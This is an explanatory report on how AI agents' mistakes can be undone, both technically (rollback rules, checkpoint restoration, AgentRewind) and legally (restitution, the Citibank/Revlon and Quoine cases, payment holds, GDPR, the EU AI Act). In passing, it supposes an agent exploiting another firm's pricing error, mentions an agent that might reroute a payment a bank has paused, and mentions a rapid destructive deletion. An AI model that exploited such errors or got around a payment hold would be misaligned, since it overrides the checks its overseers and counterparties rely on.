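A user may interrupt an agent because they have changed their mind or the agent has misunderstood them. *Revisable by Design* addresses how much of the completed work the agent should then undo. It sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact reverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible.

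The paper proves that if an action conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact reverse, somebody has to bear the cost of compensating for it. It also proves that if compensation is impossible too, no plan can fully satisfy the new instructions. Both results follow directly from the definitions of the classes, so a more capable model cannot avoid them once the agent has acted. Changing the tools can help, for example if a booking site introduces free cancellation, and so can leaving irreversible steps until later.

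The paper also claims that the share of hard-to-undo tools available for a task sets a minimum for the share of costly actions. That doesn't follow, because a count of tools doesn't show how often an agent uses each one.

The paper's earliest-conflict rule determines how far back to go. The system looks for the first action that conflicts with the new instructions and either can't be reversed or can only be compensated for. If that action is step i, the system returns to step i − 1, undoes what it can from step i onward, and makes a new plan. Returning to a later point would leave the conflict in place, while going back further would discard more work without any benefit.

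In one test, an agent planning an event completed eight steps of research and drafting, then sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. When the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead, the rule kept the first eight steps and discarded only the proposal, while starting again discarded all nine.

In 144 runs of each method with the model DeepSeek-V3, the rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while a full restart discarded 11.41. A separate copy of the model scored the final results out of 5. The rule scored 3.07 and a full restart 3.17, a difference that could easily be chance. Ignoring the new instructions scored 1.99. The rule used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than a full restart, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000.

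The researchers used simulated tools whose classes they had set in advance. They also sent the new instructions immediately after the first conflicting action, when the rule had the least to undo. In a separate simulation with a scripted agent, they varied the timing:

| When the new instructions arrived | Steps discarded by the rule | Steps discarded by a full restart |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the first hard-to-undo action | 0.49 | 5.33 |
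| About 90% of the way through | 1.28 | 6.67 |
| After all the hard-to-undo actions | 2.10 | 7.67 |

In the first case, the full restart discarded about 11 times as many steps as the rule did, but in the last it discarded less than four times as many. By then, none of the methods could fully recover, as one would expect from the proof about unavoidable losses.

For a rollback to help, the agent also has to plan well afterwards. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the agent scored 2.07 using the earliest-conflict rule and 2.08 when it ignored the new instructions. The rule still saved steps, but the agent apparently could not use them well.

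The rule can also undo too much. Suppose the agent had booked a photographer after sending the dinner proposal. The rule would cancel the photographer, even if the user still wanted one at the barbecue. The proof that the rule is the cheapest option compares it only with returning to other points, not with undoing selected steps. A record of which steps depend on which, like the one in SagaLLM, could let the agent keep the photographer.

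### Restoring the agent's memory and restoring the world

Many agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, save an agent's progress so it can continue after a crash or pause. Restoring this saved progress doesn't change anything outside the agent. If an agent pays a bill and is then restored to a point before the payment, the money is still gone, but the agent's memory has no record of the payment, so it may pay again.

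Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five widely used frameworks and found that no two behaved the same way after a restore. Some repeated completed work, in one case contrary to the framework's documentation. A developer could therefore introduce double payments just by moving an agent from one framework to another. A record of completed payments that survives the restore would help prevent this.

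*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that restores an agent's memory and its working files together. The system saves both each time the model makes a decision. When an agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to, writes itself a note on what it has learned, and starts again from there with the note in its memory.

One task required an agent to repair software while preserving six deliberately faulty test files. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the files. It then used a rewind system to return to just before that step, with a note to itself about the setting. This restored the files and kept the repairs. In another run, an agent without the rewind system tried to recreate the faulty files by hand, but their contents did not match the originals and it failed the task.

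Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring memory | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's memory without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent continued as if its later changes had never happened, while the files still contained them.

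Each time an agent submitted its work, a program checked the result and described the first requirement the agent had not met, which is help that agents would often lack in real work. Even with this help, rewinding often came too late. The agent got another chance at 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, starting from the same point. It completed the task in 30% of them when it could rewind, compared with 8% when it could only carry on. The system covers only the files in the agent's working folder, so it cannot undo a message or a payment.

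*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud computing research, covers STRATUS, a system that uses agents to repair faults in running cloud services. STRATUS rolls back failed repairs so that they don't leave the service worse off. Its success rate in repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, although this reflects the whole system and not just the rollback. According to the review, evidence on how to make agent applications reliable comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of agent applications in production.

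### When a person finds the error later

In these experiments, the signal to recover came while the agent was still working, as an error message, a failed check or a new instruction. Suppose instead that an agent emails a contract to the wrong company on Friday and updates several shared files to match. A colleague notices the mistake on Monday, after other people have edited the files and the agent has moved on to other tasks.

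Atomix would have treated the email and the file changes as final on Friday. Rewinding the whole folder could restore the files but would also erase the colleagues' edits. Under the earliest-conflict rule, the agent would try to undo everything it had done since the email, including unrelated work. The colleague needs to correct only the effects of one mistake, and none of these experiments measures how well an agent can do that.

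The mistake may also remain in the agent's stored information. If the agent saved the wrong company's address as the client's, it could use that address again on Tuesday, even after the colleague has repaired the files and asked the company to delete the contract.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It argues that people should be able to trace an agent's outside actions to the stored information that led to them. With such a record, a colleague who corrected the address could also find every message the agent had sent there. It also found more research on how agents collect and retrieve information than on correcting or removing it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability. The survey does not cover all the research, and companies may have unpublished recovery tools.

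## Which legal remedies undo an error after the fact?

If a company discovers on Monday that its agent paid the wrong supplier on Friday, restoring files will not get the money back. The supplier may refuse to return it. The law then determines whether the company can compel repayment, and what happens if the supplier has already spent the money.

An agent's mistake doesn't automatically give its user the right to undo a deal. If an agent orders a blue sofa when its user wanted a green one, the shop has done nothing wrong and can usually hold the user to the purchase, unless its returns policy or a consumer law lets buyers change their minds. Mistaken payments are generally easier to recover, because the recipient has given nothing in exchange.

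### What each remedy restores

| Remedy | When courts use it | What it restores | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | A contract has a serious defect, such as a lie by the seller | What each side gave the other | Wasted time and missed alternatives |
| Restitution | Somebody has received a benefit they have no right to keep | The benefit or its value | The cost of recovering it |
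| Reinstatement with back pay | An employer has unlawfully dismissed somebody | The job and the lost wages | Stress and missed experience |
| Annulment | A public body has made an unlawful decision | The legal position before the decision | Effects that people have already felt |
| Damages | A breach or other wrong has caused a loss | Nothing directly, as they are compensation | Whatever money cannot replace |

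Suppose an agent buys a used van for $12,000 after the seller lies about its mileage. In common-law countries such as England, the buyer can normally rescind the contract by returning the van and getting the $12,000 back. If somebody has since wrecked the van, the buyer may only be able to claim damages.

Restitution is available even if the recipient did nothing wrong. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, summarised New York's general rule that people must return money paid to them by mistake. The payer can recover the money even if the mistake was careless, so giving an agent poor instructions does not by itself defeat a company's claim.

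Reinstatement gets more expensive with delay. In the US, the National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to rehire a worker fired for union activity and pay their lost wages, minus what they earned elsewhere. If a worker on $4,000 a month is out for ten months and earns $15,000 in another job, the employer owes $40,000 − $15,000 = $25,000. Each further month without other work adds $4,000.

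Annulment removes an unlawful decision, but the public body can often make a new one. If a licensing office refused an application without considering the evidence, it may have to reconsider and could lawfully refuse again. Courts can also limit how far back an annulment reaches. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have had the option of cancelling a decision for the future while leaving its past effects in place. They consider, among other factors, whether people relied on the decision in good faith.

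### Void acts and acts that stand until set aside

A void act never had legal effect, while a voidable one counts as valid until somebody with the right to do so sets it aside. In Singapore, the chief justice, Menon (2020), in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, explained how both can result from a mistake by one side about a fundamental term of a contract:

- The contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake.
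- It is voidable if the other side ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably, for example by taking unfair advantage.

If neither applies, the contract stands. Suppose an agent lists a $2,000 laptop for $20. A buyer who realises the price must be wrong and orders fifty has no valid contract under Singapore law. If the agent lists the laptop for $1,800 instead, a buyer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop has to honour the sale. Otherwise, as Menon points out, nobody could rely on a contract, because the other side could always claim to have meant something else.

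The difference matters most when the buyer has already sold the laptop to somebody else. If the first sale was void, the buyer never owned the laptop and usually could not pass ownership on. If it was only voidable, the buyer owned it for a time. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules that the states have adopted, somebody who then buys and pays for it in good faith can keep it. The shop would have to pursue the first buyer for money, because it can get the laptop itself back only by acting before the resale.

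Official decisions are usually closer to voidable contracts. In the European Union, people must normally treat an EU institution's decision as lawful until a court annuls it or the institution withdraws it. Only an extremely serious and obvious defect makes a decision void without a ruling. An unlawful decision can therefore keep affecting people while it is being challenged.

### When somebody has relied on the error

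Having to return a mistaken payment can harm a recipient who has already acted on it. The change-of-position defence protects recipients who spent money, or gave something up, because they reasonably believed the payment was theirs.

Suppose a company's AI agent pays a freelancer $5,000 instead of $500, and the freelancer reasonably assumes the extra $4,500 is a bonus. If they spend $1,500 of it on a holiday they would not otherwise have taken, the company can recover only $3,000. If they spend the $1,500 on rent, the company can still recover the full $4,500, because the rent was due anyway.

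A good-faith buyer has stronger protection than a recipient who changed position. Park (2022) explains the difference in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, a separate opinion by one of the three appeal judges in the same New York case. A change of position reduces a claim by the amount of the recipient's justified reliance, but someone who bought property without knowing about an earlier mistake can keep all of it, because they gave something of value in return.

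Under these defences, delay costs the person seeking correction money. If the freelancer spends an extra $100 a day because of the overpayment, the company can recover $3,500 after ten days and nothing after 45. But reliance counts only until the recipient learns of the mistake, so a clear notice on the second day would preserve $4,300 of the claim, even if the freelancer took another month to repay it. The company should send the notice as soon as it knows about the overpayment, without waiting to find out why the agent made it.

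Recipients could argue that the law should make payers bear the cost of their own mistakes, so that payers take more care. Park replies that if the payer asks for the money back before anyone has relied on it, nobody else has been harmed, and the trouble and expense of recovering it already give the payer a reason to be careful. This argument is strongest when the recipient can return the money easily, and weaker when the recipient has to spend days dealing with a stranger's error.

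### Citibank's $894 million mistake

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them only $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent $894 million of its own money, which repaid the outstanding loan three years early.

Citibank's software had no simple way to make the interest payment. Staff had to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. To do that, they had to tick three boxes and enter the account number for each. One employee entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it, but all three wrongly believed that one box was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. The employee clicked "yes" because they expected the interest to leave.

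Citibank sent the money at about 6 p.m. on August 11. Staff found the error at around 9:30 the next morning during a routine comparison of accounts. They first blamed the software and spent part of the day working out what had happened. The bank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., about 20 hours after the payment and five hours after noticing the error.

Investment managers representing about 200 lenders returned around $385 million. Ten others, representing 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong financial reason to keep it: Revlon was in such poor shape that its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the loans behind that $500 million had a market value of only about $100 million to $150 million.

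Citibank sued within a week, and a court froze the disputed money while the case continued. On February 16, 2021, a federal trial court in New York ruled that the managers could keep it, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The court relied on an exception called discharge for value, which protects a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not cause the mistake or have notice of it. The lenders had received what Revlon owed them, to the cent. The trial judge found it reasonable to believe that the payment was deliberate, because a bank as sophisticated as Citibank seemed unlikely to send nearly $1 billion by accident.

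Such accidents may be less unusual than the judge thought. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

On September 8, 2022, the Second Circuit overturned the ruling for two reasons. The first was that the managers had enough warning signs to make a careful person ask questions:

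- The loan agreement required advance notice of early repayment, and none had come.
- Revlon appeared to be insolvent and had no obvious way to find the money.
- Revlon could have bought back some of the debt for far less than its full value.
- Only four days earlier, Revlon had made investors an offer designed to avoid having to repay this loan early.

The trial judge had asked whether the managers reasonably believed the payment was genuine, but the appeals court asked whether a careful person who stood to lose money if the payment was a mistake would have checked. A phone call to Citibank would have settled the matter, and none of the managers made one. Six of the ten did not know about the extra money until Citibank told them of the error, but the court held them to the same standard because the warning signs were available to all of them.

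The second reason was that Revlon did not have to repay the loan until 2023. The trial court had relied on a 1991 ruling in which New York's highest court let a bank keep a mistaken payment of nearly $2 million. But in that case the debt was already due, and the bank had demanded repayment. The Citibank lenders had no right to the money yet, so returning it would leave them with the loan they had agreed to. Park would have decided the case on this point alone.

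The managers also argued that people need to be able to treat bank transfers as final. The Second Circuit agreed that finality matters, but not that it always outweighs the duty to return mistaken payments. Under the 1991 case, if an agent accidentally pays off a debt that is already due, and the creditor has no reason to suspect a mistake, even a prompt request to return the money may fail in New York.

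Citibank detected its error in about 15 hours, but the dispute over the remaining $500 million lasted more than two years. The appeals court took over 11 months to rule after the hearing, and Revlon filed for bankruptcy in the meantime. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the main opinion, apologised for the delay. The judges had considered referring the question to New York's highest court, but decided against it partly because this would probably have added at least another year.

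### Quoine's reversed trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98% of the orders that kept prices on the exchange steady, using a program that followed prices elsewhere. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and another cryptocurrency, ether. Quoine received no error message because somebody had turned off that type of alert.

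Over six days, other traders used up the remaining orders. On April 19, with few orders left, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The best offers came from the software of B2C2, a trading company. When it had too few market prices to work from, B2C2's software used a preset price of 10 bitcoins per ether, while the market price was about 0.04.

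B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the ether's value of 12 bitcoins. One of the buyers had only about 13.5 bitcoins, but the exchange, Quoine, had no check to stop it from spending some 3,000 on that customer's behalf. The next day Quoine noticed the trades, cancelled them and restored everyone's balances, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's correction was quick and nearly complete, but it was a breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible", and the Court of Appeal held that this applied to Quoine as well as its customers. Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had posted the statement only a month earlier without telling customers that their contract had changed. The court added that the clause would not have helped anyway, because it covered prices that the system had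 miscalculated, whereas B2C2's software had offered the price it was programmed to offer.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. Nobody at either company had seen the trades before they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Menon and three other judges therefore looked at what its programmer, Boonen, had known when writing it, and at anything Boonen or whoever was running it had learned before the trades.

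The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the preset price, and had set out to exploit this. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen had thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority accepted these findings and held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Because the contracts were valid, B2C2 was entitled to the bitcoins and Quoine could not claim them back as an unjust gain.

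The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have allowed the reversal. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known about the trades as they happened. In his view, anyone who had seen them would have realised that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 itself emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority objected that both sides had chosen to trade through software without a final human check, so a court should not invent one afterwards. That is a good reason to enforce ordinary automated trades, even bad ones. It is less persuasive for a price 250 times the market rate, which neither side would have agreed to in person. Mance's approach would let people correct such obvious errors, but traders would be less sure which unusual trades they could rely on.

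The majority's test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. Such an agent may offer a price that nobody chose in advance, so the programmer's intentions reveal little about why it did so. The judgment covers only deterministic programs, but it also takes into account what people learn before a contract forms. In Singapore, if a supervisor sees that an agent is exploiting another company's pricing error and lets it continue, that knowledge could therefore count against the agent's user.

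### How a changing price affects the remedy

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, B2C2 won, but the trial judge, Thorley (2019), decided that it was entitled only to damages, not the bitcoins. The price of bitcoin had risen so much since the trades that handing over the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

According to Cryptonewz (2019), a bitcoin was worth about $1,300 at the time of the trades and $3,850 at the time of the trial ruling, so the value of the 3,092 coins had risen from about $4 million to almost $12 million. Valuing them at the earlier date would reduce the award by roughly $8 million. The trial dealt only with whether Quoine was liable and left the amount for later.

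If the price had fallen instead, Quoine could have bought replacement coins cheaply, and handing them over would have been much less of a hardship. A delay can change which remedy a court will order and how much that remedy is worth. This is a particular risk for agents that trade volatile assets such as shares or currencies.

Quoine reversed the trades after a one-day delay, but by then B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges. Mance noted that a court setting aside a contract for mistake would protect outsiders with a legitimate interest, although nobody in this case argued that those sales prevented the reversal. The sales could still affect the amount of damages, because taking the coins back could leave B2C2 short of bitcoins that its software had already sold.

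### Rules for automated contracts

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviews the deal. The term is broad and includes an ordinary online checkout. Section 10 gives individuals a limited right to undo their own mistakes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent.

Suppose a person means to buy one concert ticket and types 11. If the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation page, they can undo the purchase. To do so, they must tell the seller promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the tickets, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

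The right covers an error the individual made. If the person correctly asks for one ticket and their own AI agent orders 11, section 10 does not clearly help them. It also does not clearly help a company whose purchasing agent makes a mistake with a supplier's sales agent. The contract and the general law of mistake govern those cases. A confirmation page may also protect less than it seems to, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can confirm the wrong order as easily as it placed it.

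The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), deals more directly with unexpected behaviour by software. It is a template for national laws, with no force in a country until that country adopts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it treats an automated system's actions as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose. A company therefore could not escape a contract just by saying its agent had acted on its own.

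Surprising actions are an exception. The other side cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If a purchasing agent offers a supplier $40,000 for a $400 printer, the supplier would probably have to treat the offer as a mistake. If the agent offers $450, the supplier could hold the agent's company to the deal.

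Under this rule, the dispute between Quoine and B2C2 would still have been difficult. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but B2C2 did not see the trades until the next morning. A court would have to decide whether it is enough that someone at B2C2 would have recognised the error immediately if they had been watching. The same problem will arise whenever two agents make a deal while the people responsible for them are not watching.

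## How does the law limit harm while a correction is pending?

Citibank waited more than two years to establish its right to about $500 million, and a court order froze the money in the meantime. Few people with a disputed payment or a false record can go to court for such an order, so some laws limit the harm of waiting without requiring a lawsuit. For example, they make a bank temporarily credit the customer with the disputed money or let the bank delay sending a payment. Lawmakers mostly had errors by banks, sellers and record-keepers in mind, so these laws don't always cover a mistake by someone's own AI agent.

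### Treating the complaint as right for now

Suppose a US bank takes $800 from a customer's account for an $80 electricity bill. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, sets out what happens next. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes the procedure in the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*:

1. The customer reports the error, by phone or in writing, within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it.
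2. The bank investigates promptly and normally decides within 10 business days. It can ask for written confirmation but can't wait for it before starting.
3. If the bank needs longer, it must credit the disputed $720 to the account within those 10 business days, plus any interest, and let the customer spend it. This is a provisional credit. The bank then has until 45 days after the report to decide, or 90 days for some payments, including debit card purchases.
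4. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day and refunds any fees the error caused.
5. If it finds no error, it explains why in writing and can take the credit back. For five business days after giving notice, it must still honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

A provisional credit shortens the customer's wait for the $720 from as much as 45 days to about two weeks, but it doesn't speed up the investigation. The bank goes without the money until the investigation ends. A customer whose rent is due in the first week may still miss the payment.

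The bank also risks being unable to recover a credit that turns out to be unjustified, because the customer may have spent the money or closed the account, as FinTech Futures' *CFPB Field Hearing* points out. Suppose 30% of complaints are wrong and the bank can't recover the credit in 10% of those cases. Its average loss on a $720 complaint is then 0.3 × 0.1 × $720 = $21.60, which is small compared with what each customer has at stake.

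Banks do not always follow the procedure. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, bank examiners have found institutions that took more than 10 business days and gave the credit late or not at all. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* bars banks from charging for the process if there was an error, and advises them to avoid charges that would deter honest complaints even if there wasn't.

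Regulation E may not help if the customer's own agent pays the wrong person. A bank that follows the agent's instruction exactly has not made an incorrect transfer. The transfer may not count as unauthorised either, because the definition generally excludes payments by a person the customer gave access to the account. An AI agent is not a person, so it is unclear whether that exclusion applies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives similar temporary protection against false records. Suppose a letting company's agent wrongly records that a tenant owes €900. Under *Article 18 Right to restriction of processing*, the tenant can contest the record and have the company restrict its use while the company checks it. The company can keep the record but needs the tenant's permission for most other uses, according to *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* from Ireland's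 Data Protection Commission. Exceptions include legal claims and the protection of another person's rights. The restriction limits the spread of harm because the company normally can't pass the €900 debt on to other landlords during the check.

Guidance differs on whether a company needs the tenant's consent to lift the restriction once it has confirmed that the record is correct. Article 18 ties the restriction to the time needed for checking, and the Irish regulator likewise says it lasts until the company has determined whether the data is accurate. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, suggests that the company does need consent, and should otherwise delete the record or have its data protection officer consult the regulator. That seems stricter than Article 18 requires, and it would let a tenant who really owed €900 block the record indefinitely by refusing consent.

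### Deadlines and passing corrections on

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a deadline but doesn't give temporary protection of this kind. If somebody disputes an item on their credit report, the credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. Within five business days, the bureau must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the item. The bureau must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify, so a company that ignores the bureau's questions loses the dispute.

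Other lenders can still see the item during the investigation. If a mortgage offer expires in three weeks, a correction on day 28 meets the legal deadline but comes too late for the borrower.

Correcting the original record does not correct copies held elsewhere. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018) puts the same duty on the EU's own institutions and entitles people to ask who the recipients were. In the US, a credit bureau must tell earlier recipients about a deletion only if the person asks and names them. The request can cover anyone who received a report in the previous six months, or two years if the report was for employment.

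The GDPR's approach suits agents better, because a user may not know where an agent has sent information. But the organisation can only notify the recipients if it has kept a record of them. Recipients may also have already acted on the false information, for instance by rejecting a tenant.

### Short windows that protect finality

Stock exchanges allow little time for correction because traders need to know quickly which trades will stand. Under US exchanges' rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, a trader generally has 30 minutes after a trade to ask the exchange to cancel it. The price must also be far enough from a reference price; for a stock worth more than $50, the usual threshold outside regular hours is 6%. Exchange staff normally decide within another 30 minutes, and at the latest by the start of trading the next day.

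Knight Capital's window for requesting review of its first trades would have closed before staff stopped the router, although exchanges can review trades on their own initiative. During regular hours, exchanges now rely mainly on price bands that prevent trades at extreme prices, and a trade inside the bands generally stands. These rules don't help when an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price, since only the quantity is wrong.

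A short correction window protects the people on the other side of the trade. Somebody who bought shares from a malfunctioning program may resell them within minutes, and if the original trade were cancelled the next week, they would owe shares they no longer had.

### Delays before an act takes effect

A hold allows people to correct a payment before the money reaches anyone else. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a UK bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the business day after it receives the order. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer, it can take until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. For an order that arrives on Monday, the bank must find those grounds by the end of Tuesday and, unless it would be unlawful, tell the payer by then why it has delayed the payment and what information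 it needs. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday.

*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) introduced this power for payments in sterling within the UK. It doesn't cover payments that the recipient initiates, such as ordinary card purchases. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious.

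A bank may be able to pause a payment if a fraudster has tricked an agent with a fake invoice. It cannot use this power when the agent adds a zero to a genuine invoice, even if the payment looks wrong, because nobody has been dishonest.

The pause gives the bank a chance to talk to the payer, who may trust the fraudster. Some firms told the FCA that if a bank only refused the payment, the payer might send it through another bank. The FCA confirmed that banks can use the time to try to persuade the payer not to send it that way. An agent might also try another route if a payment failed, so the bank's warning needs to reach the person responsible for the agent.

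Some consumer laws require a waiting period for every transaction of a certain type. A US homeowner who takes out a loan against their home usually has three business days to cancel, and the lender must normally withhold the money until that period ends. The homeowner does not have to show that anything went wrong.

EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of receiving the goods. Unlike a true hold, this right lets the seller deliver first, but it too requires no reason. If an agent orders a blue sofa instead of a green one, the buyer can send it back, though they may have to pay for the return. The right does not cover made-to-order sofas, or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. These are hard to resell, so the law protects the seller in the cases where an agent's mistake would cost the most to undo.

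### Asking a court to stop an act

A preliminary injunction is a court order that can stop somebody from acting until the court has decided the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court set out four things that the person asking for one must show:

- They are likely to win the case.
- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours them.
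- The order is in the public interest.

Environmental groups sued to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts accepted that a "possibility" of irreparable harm could be enough for a preliminary injunction if the rest of the case was strong, but the Supreme Court required the harm to be likely. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm the groups described, and it removed the two restrictions the Navy had challenged.

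Harm is irreparable if a court could not adequately put it right later. A financial loss often fails this test because the court can order repayment at the end of the case. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to stop the government from dismissing an employee whose main losses were income and reputation, since she could seek back pay. A company that learned its agent had scheduled a $10,000 payment to the wrong supplier would have the same difficulty showing irreparable harm. If the agent was about to publish a trade secret held in confidence for another company, that other company would have a stronger case, because no later order could make the information secret again.

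The irreparable harm test can underestimate harm during the wait, since an employee may lose their home before any back pay arrives. Courts do sometimes treat a financial loss as irreparable, for example if it would destroy a business before trial or if the other side will probably be unable to pay.

Even an emergency order takes hours or days to obtain, so it could not have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. It is more useful against an action that an agent has scheduled or keeps repeating, when the company running the agent refuses to stop it.

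### Corrective duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, some companies that supply AI systems must correct faults and report serious harm. Its strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for loans. An agent that books hotels would not normally count as high-risk.

Under Article 20, a supplier that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the companies that use the system. These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

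Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The general limit is 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, says the reports should help authorities detect risks early and act quickly.

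It is less clear when this reporting duty starts to have a practical effect. Article 73 was not postponed, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Act's remaining provisions took effect on August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, and until they apply, there may be no systems for which anyone has to report.

Once Article 73 applies, it could delay repairs. A supplier must inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This preserves evidence, but it means a supplier that wants to experiment with fixes has to notify the authorities first.

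Separate duties already cover the most capable general-purpose models, including those that power many agents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

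An incident report mainly benefits other users of the same system, if the authorities or the developer act before the error happens again. It does not restore anything for the person harmed.

### What a mistaken complaint costs

Each of these measures can also harm somebody who has done nothing wrong:

| Measure | Cost if there was no error or fraud | What limits the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional credit | The bank goes without the money and may never recover it | The bank can avoid giving credit by deciding within 10 business days |
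| Restricting data | An organisation cannot make normal use of accurate data | The restriction lasts only while it checks |
| Credit-report deadline | Lenders may lose sight of a real debt that nobody verified in time | The bureau can restore the item if the lender certifies it |
| Review of a trade | The other trader does not know whether the trade will stand | The exchange usually decides within 30 minutes |
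| Payment pause | The payer and recipient wait up to three extra business days | The bank covers the payer's resulting charges and interest |
| Preliminary injunction | The other side has to stop a lawful activity | The court can require security to cover its losses |
| Withdrawing an AI system | Users lose a system that worked properly | The supplier can restore it after checking |

Withdrawal rights are different because the buyer can use them without having a complaint. The seller bears the cost whether there was a real mistake or the buyer changed their mind, and probably passes some of it on to all customers through higher prices.

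Security for an injunction works only if it is large enough to cover the loss from a wrongful order. Suppose a court stops a company's agent from sending out a holiday promotion, then finds in January that the promotion was lawful. If the company lost $80,000 in sales and the court required only $20,000 in security, the company may have no way to recover the other $60,000, which is the kind of lasting loss the injunction was meant to prevent.

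The UK payment rules leave a similar gap. The FCA interprets the bank's liability narrowly, so the bank must cover a late-payment fee but not a missed investment. If a pause delays a £10,000 share purchase by three days and the price rises 5%, the payer needs another £500 to buy the same shares, which the bank does not have to pay.

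## What did late correction repair in large failures of automated decision-making?

Legal protections for people who complain work only if somebody accepts the complaint and acts on it. Authorities took years to remedy three large public failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment-fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

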